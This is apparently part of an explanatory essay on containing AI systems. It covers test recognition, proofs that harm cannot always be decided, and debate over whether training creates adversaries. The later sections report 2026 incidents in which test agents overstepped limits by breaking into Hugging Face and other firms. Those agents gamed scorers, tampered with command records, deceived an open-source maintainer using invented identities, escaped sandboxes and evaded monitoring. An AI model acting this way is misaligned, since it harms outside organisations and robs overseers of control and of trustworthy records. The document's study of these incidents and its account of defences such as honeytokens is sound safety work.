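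A model that can identify tests from transcripts when asked may not notice that it is being tested while it works. But some models say unprompted that they might be in a test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Such counts are hard to interpret, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, or may mention them and behave no differently. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, bad behaviour became moderately more common. This is better evidence than the remarks that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, though interfering with a model's internals can have other effects too.

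The problem of models recognizing tests had grown by early 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for their developers, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Another case from 2026 involves the same model, Opus 4.6, and BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two of the questions, after long and fruitless searches, the model guessed that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. Anthropic did not regard this as an alignment failure, because the model had been told to find the answer, with no restrictions on how it searched.

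None of these measurements establishes a motive. A model trained on thousands of published benchmarks would almost inevitably learn to recognise some tests, and it may behave just as well when it doesn't recognise one.

A model can behave differently in tests and in real use without planning to. If developers train it to refuse harmful requests mainly with examples that look like tests, it may learn to refuse only requests that look like tests. This failure to generalise is a fixed threat, because the model isn't trying to get around anything. It should shrink once developers find it and train on more realistic examples. An adversary, however, would look for a new way to tell tests from real use whenever developers removed an old one. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to remove the cues one by one and see whether the difference in behaviour kept returning in forms that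 served the same goal.

The Volkswagen case fits this distinction because the cars had no goals. Their software followed fixed rules, and the adversary was the company, which knew the test and wrote the rules to pass it. Babcock and colleagues predicted that an AGI that knew about a test would likely want to pass it, even if the test was for a property it lacked. The same system would then have both the software's ability to detect a test and the company's motive to pass it, but high scores for evaluation awareness are evidence only of the ability.

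### Why no program can check every program

If testing can mislead, a developer might prefer to prove a system safe by analysing its code before running it. Some researchers have argued that such a proof is mathematically impossible for a sufficiently capable system. Their argument goes back to work on computer viruses.

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) uses "virus" to mean a program that infects other programs. Suppose a perfect detector, D, can examine any program and correctly report whether it is a virus. Someone can then write a program that runs D on its own code. If D reports a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't one. If D reports that the program is harmless, it infects the next file it finds, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector exists.

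The attacker writes the contradictory program after the detector is built and with access to it. In a simpler example from Cohen, a detector finds one particular virus by looking for the number 1234567 in a program's first line, and an attacker who knows this can change the line to 123456. For every detector there is some virus that can get past it, even though any particular virus can be caught by some detector.

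Alan Turing had proved a more general result in 1936, about the *halting problem*. The problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that running the program doesn't solve this, because a program that hasn't stopped after a million steps may still stop on the next one. Turing showed, by an argument much like Cohen's, that every other method also fails for some programs.

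Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. The strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world. The proof has four steps:

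1. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then carries out a harmful action.
2. The new program reaches the harmful action only if T stops. It therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I.
3. A procedure that could always decide whether a program is harmful could therefore decide whether any T stops on any I.
4. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so no procedure can always decide whether a program is harmful.

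The new program in this proof is two lines long. Neither T nor the harmful action has to involve intelligence, so the theorem applies equally to a badly written payroll program and doesn't explain why an intelligent opponent is harder to contain than an ordinary bug.

The theorem also concerns perfect discrimination between harmful and harmless programs, which is more than safety requires. Operators who refuse to run anything prevent all harm from the machine without deciding which programs are harmful, but they lose its benefits. A checker can likewise approve only the programs it can prove harmless. It will reject some harmless ones, and by the theorem, no checker can avoid this entirely without approving some harmful ones or failing to give an answer. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with other unsolvable problems that programmers handle approximately, and conclude that a small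 rate of error will always remain.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, objects that developers need to understand only the program they are building, so they don't need a method that works for every program. Mathematicians can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, in programming, the seL4 kernel has been proved to meet its specification.

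Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program. The difficulty then remains even for a single machine, because its inputs can vary endlessly. They also argued that verified programs are too restricted for problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that an AI system could be designed not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation in principle, but people choose to carry out the ones that help them.

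CSER is right about the theorem, but the assumption is plausible because many AI agents write and run code as part of their ordinary work. A time limit would still block the proof. If the program T may run for at most a million steps, a checker can run it in isolation for that many steps and see whether it stops.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because an input of only 300 bits, or about 38 characters, has 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

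Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A judging program replaces any output that fails its test with a harmless standard reply, so the combined system produces only approved outputs, whatever the network computes. But somebody has to write a judging program that captures what people want, which may be as hard as the original problem.

An agent can also undo the guarantee by running the network in a loop that ends only when the network produces a certain output, because that output may never come. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the loop to end. The judge also assesses only one output at a time, so it may approve a series of actions that do harm in combination, as with the banks' secure processors.

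All real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Evans points out that a machine that has taken more steps than it has possible states must have repeated a state and will never stop. The number of states is so large that this rarely helps. The main obstacles to predicting a large AI system's behaviour are its size, the complexity of its surroundings and the lack of a precise definition of harm, and these would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

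### Whether to build something that needs containing

Yudkowsky has argued for many years that AI developers need what Schneier called the *security mindset*, the habit of asking how a system could fail. In a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, he distinguished this from imagining likely attacks and blocking each one. An ordinarily cautious programmer hides and encrypts the password file. A programmer with the security mindset also stores only scrambled passwords in it, so that a thief who reads the file gains much less. The argument for the system's safety then depends on fewer assumptions.

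Yudkowsky's *non-adversarial principle* is that developers should avoid building an AI system that would try to defeat them, rather than build one and then try to stop it. If a system would disable its off switch given the chance, protecting the switch better leaves the main fault in place, and the developers should find out why the system would disable it. They can still protect the switch or keep the system off the internet as a precaution, but their first line of defence should be a system that doesn't try to get around them.

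The principle follows from how hard it is to defend against a more capable opponent, whose strategies the designers can't list in advance. But the designers can't learn from the principle how to build a system that has no reason to oppose them, or how to know that they have succeeded.

That uncertainty is the main reason to want containment as a second line of defense. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having goals that conflict with its developers', and containment would stop such a system 90% of the time. The chance of a failure is then 1% instead of 10%. If the system were so capable that containment stopped it only 10% of the time, the chance would be 9%, and containment would add very little.

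Babcock and colleagues matched the strength of containment to the system. Light containment takes about as much effort as using a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment, such as allowing only multiple-choice answers, severely limits the system's usefulness. They thought light containment was enough for the AI research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for systems that could improve themselves. Some researchers now study how to get useful work out of models they do not trust, generally assuming that the models are not yet much more capable than the people and programs checking them.

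Others have less faith in containment. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by Yampolskiy, considers powerful AI systems uncontainable and quotes an earlier statement that researchers generally agree on this. It also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a perfectly leakproof system would be impossible, or at least pointless because nobody outside could learn anything from it. Yampolskiy had co-written the more hopeful proposal with Babcock and Kramár four years earlier. The two positions are compatible if containment works only until systems reach a certain level of capability, but nobody knows what that level is.

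Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, rejects the comparison with security at an earlier step in the argument. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argued that training a neural network has little in common with defending a computer. A bank has intelligent opponents from the day it opens, but nobody is searching for the developers' mistakes during training unless the training has already produced a system that does so, and Pope sees no good reason to expect that by default. Developers who assume an adversary may therefore mistake ordinary errors for plots and reject effective methods because an imaginary opponent could defeat them.

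Later that year, in *AI Is Easy to Control*, Pope and Nora Belrose added that developers have far more control over a network than anyone has over a person or an animal. They can see every numerical value inside it, and training adjusts every weight directly towards the behaviour they reward. Pope and Belrose also don't regard jailbreaks as rebellion, because a jailbroken model is doing what its user wants.

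This is a strong objection to step 1. A defence's failure against an adaptive attacker is no evidence that a trained model will become one. But seeing every weight is far from understanding what the weights do, and training rewards the behaviour that developers observe. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could therefore earn the same reward as a model with the goals developers want. Pope and Yudkowsky agree that developers should avoid creating an adversary, but disagree about how likely ordinary training is to create one. Existing measurements of evaluation awareness can't settle that disagreement.

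Even if Pope is right about training, prompt injection can still turn a model with no hostile goals against its operators. They then face a human attacker's intentions combined with the model's speed and access, so they need limits on what the model can do.

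## What the incidents of 2026 show about containment

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested on their cyberattack skills acted against real companies and people outside the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each reported such cases. These cases are relevant to the least certain step in the argument for containment, that an AI system may have goals that conflict with its developers'.

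### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had also broken into four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

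The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data stored inside, as proof. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of these agents. It then let three investigators examine what had happened. They came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

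*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

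Many of the agents had an impossible task. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the test programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around one, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

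The attack began on July 11. Most of the agents stopped early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. By then the agents had reached private database records and private code.

Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' aims from the reasoning text each agent wrote as it worked. They had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these figures in detail.

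The agents did several things that an adaptive adversary would do. They chose a target that nobody had given them, and they divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. They also recovered from a reset. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI investigated an outage that agents had caused and replaced the affected system with a clean copy, which erased all its messages. By July 8 a new set of agents was exchanging messages again, so the reset had achieved little. Some agents also appear to have kept copies of their notes on the message board, where the notes would survive a reset of the agent's own memory.

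The agents also tampered with evidence. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out having missed more skilful ones. The agents' reasoning about this tampering concerned the automated scorer. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

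The agents showed little sign of a lasting goal opposed to OpenAI's. The agent that had sent many of the assignments seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once it found no link to its own task, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, at least one treated this as a technical fault and decided to wait until the service recovered.

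### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that the incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation.

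The Anthropic models that compromised real-world systems during testing were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models did not have to overcome a barrier to get out, so these cases are weaker evidence that models adjust to obstacles than the attack on Hugging Face is.

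Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who watched 3,000 runs would have a 12% chance of seeing even one case. Behaviour this rare takes a very large number of tests to find, even for a developer who can copy the system at will.

### Nineteen actions in AISI's tests

AISI found unsanctioned behaviour much more often. In its *Incident Report* (2026), agents based on seven models attempted simulated cyberattacks in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet between July 25 and 28. Agents based on Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, included at least one unsanctioned action.

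In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left.

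These agents chose targets, adjusted to obstacles and coordinated with each other. They also tried to deceive real people, which OpenAI's agents seldom did. But none of them tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. This is only weak evidence that they weren't opposing AISI, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they had less reason to break out.

AISI couldn't say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Its 21% for Mythos 5 and Anthropic's one in 23,500 aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the internet, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Later agents in AISI's runs could also build on what earlier ones had left, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that how often agents behave this way depends heavily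 on the task and the set-up.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) names Google and Meta among the companies that have also reported agents going rogue, but describes neither case.

### OpenAI's September pause

In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls because of the Hugging Face incident, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. The 11-day pause ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

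The model again found a gap in its restrictions. But a single model with limited access is much weaker evidence of an active opponent than hundreds of agents coordinating an attack. OpenAI's account does not make clear whether the model had a particular target.

### Misconfiguration or an opponent

The cases could all have resulted from ordinary mistakes in test design, which any system searching hard for a high score would have exposed. The companies have mostly explained them this way. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the misunderstanding with its partner rather than any deliberate attempt to escape. OpenAI said that its models had acted only to solve the evaluation problem. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved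 somewhat cautiously.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". A genie in a story grants a wish as worded, with results the wisher never wanted.

Others see early evidence that containment now faces an active opponent. ExploitGym's instructions made clear that only the specified flaw counted, and the agents discussed this rule at length while trying to get around it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major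 warning shot".

Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the others. They ended their runs early, or took risks that would probably make them fail, so that the remaining agents could learn about the scorer from the results. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own task. However, many of them thought they had already lost their own score, and one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

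The two explanations are compatible. Adversaries usually get in through somebody's mistake, as banks found with cash machines and electricity suppliers found with meters. OpenAI's agents were adversaries of the scorer during their tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that they had any goal beyond those tasks.

Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder in either case, but what developers should do next depends on the explanation. If impossible tasks and badly configured networks caused the behaviour, correcting them should largely end it. But a system with a lasting goal that conflicts with its developers' goals would look for another gap after each repair.

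Impossible tasks can't be the only reason agents take unsanctioned actions. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits. But in others, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test this directly by running the same agents again with solvable tasks, or by telling them truthfully that the flag alone was enough to pass. Agents aiming only for a high score should then submit the flag and stop. If they kept contacting each other, hid their activity from people when their score didn't depend on it, or pursued the same aim in unrelated tasks, a lasting goal would be a better explanation.

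Nobody could run this experiment on the main model during the investigation. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers couldn't use it. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has argued an investigation should answer such questions, and in particular should establish whether specific training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned measures address the cause.

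The investigation had other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

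Anthropic has since tested the question more directly. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside. A second, sealed sandbox surrounded each one, so an agent that got out could do no real harm. Some tasks were impossible without going outside the first sandbox, but the instructions did not allow it.

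The test used 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Four recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of the scenarios. They misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Two older models did so more often, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7% and Mythos 5 in 25.8%.

When O'Rahilly and Kaviani added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions, the models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The recent models then did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. That favours the simpler explanation, at least for these models, since an opponent would not stop at a barrier just because somebody had explained it. But Mythos 5 still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of the scenarios after being told the rules.

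The lower rates of misuse might also mean that newer models are better at recognising tests. In their reasoning, the four recent models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the older two. Suppose the recent models never misused anything when they mentioned a test. Their rate in the remaining scenarios would then be at most

1.6% / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 5%

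which is still well below the older models' rates. Suspicion that the models put into words therefore can't explain the whole improvement, but a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. O'Rahilly said that other experiments at Anthropic suggested the opposite effect, in which Claude may keep to restrictions better when it takes a situation as real. The Russian article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports this remark.

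### Tests without the usual safeguards

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI's models ran with reduced safeguards, Anthropic's ran without theirs during the three breaches, and the Siren test left out the protections used in commercial versions. Wijk and colleagues thought such filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face.

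The rates from these tests therefore don't apply to public chatbots and coding assistants. They are more relevant to a developer's own research environment, where models may have fewer restrictions and more access. Filters also wouldn't show which explanation is right, since they can block an action without changing why a model attempts it.

### Changes in practice

AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access in a test. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. In July, its general security monitoring issued an alert three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, but staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is checking that its tasks can be solved as intended, and plans an outside review by METR.

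Anthropic suspended its cyber tests and tightened their controls. It also temporarily halted some AI training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Its monitoring had also not covered every task in which models used tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a broader monitoring system that checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to a more thorough automated investigator.

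The September incident happened despite these changes. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before resuming training with internet access blocked. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit.

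The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses. On October 22, they reported that one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

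The Siren test provides some evidence that simple measures help, though only for Anthropic's models in scenarios Anthropic designed. Besides stating the rules, O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave the models a tool for reporting a gap in the sandbox. This reduced the share of scenarios in which models went outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points.

Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) proposes a defence for agents that leave containment anyway. A honeytoken is a decoy, such as a fake password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If an agent uses one, the system can detect this and stop the agent. If a tenth of the passwords within an agent's reach are decoys and it can't tell which, it has a 65% chance of using at least one decoy when it tries ten passwords. The defender can tell the agent that there are decoys, as long as it keeps secret which passwords they are. An agent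 that wants to avoid detection then has a reason to leave the real passwords alone too.
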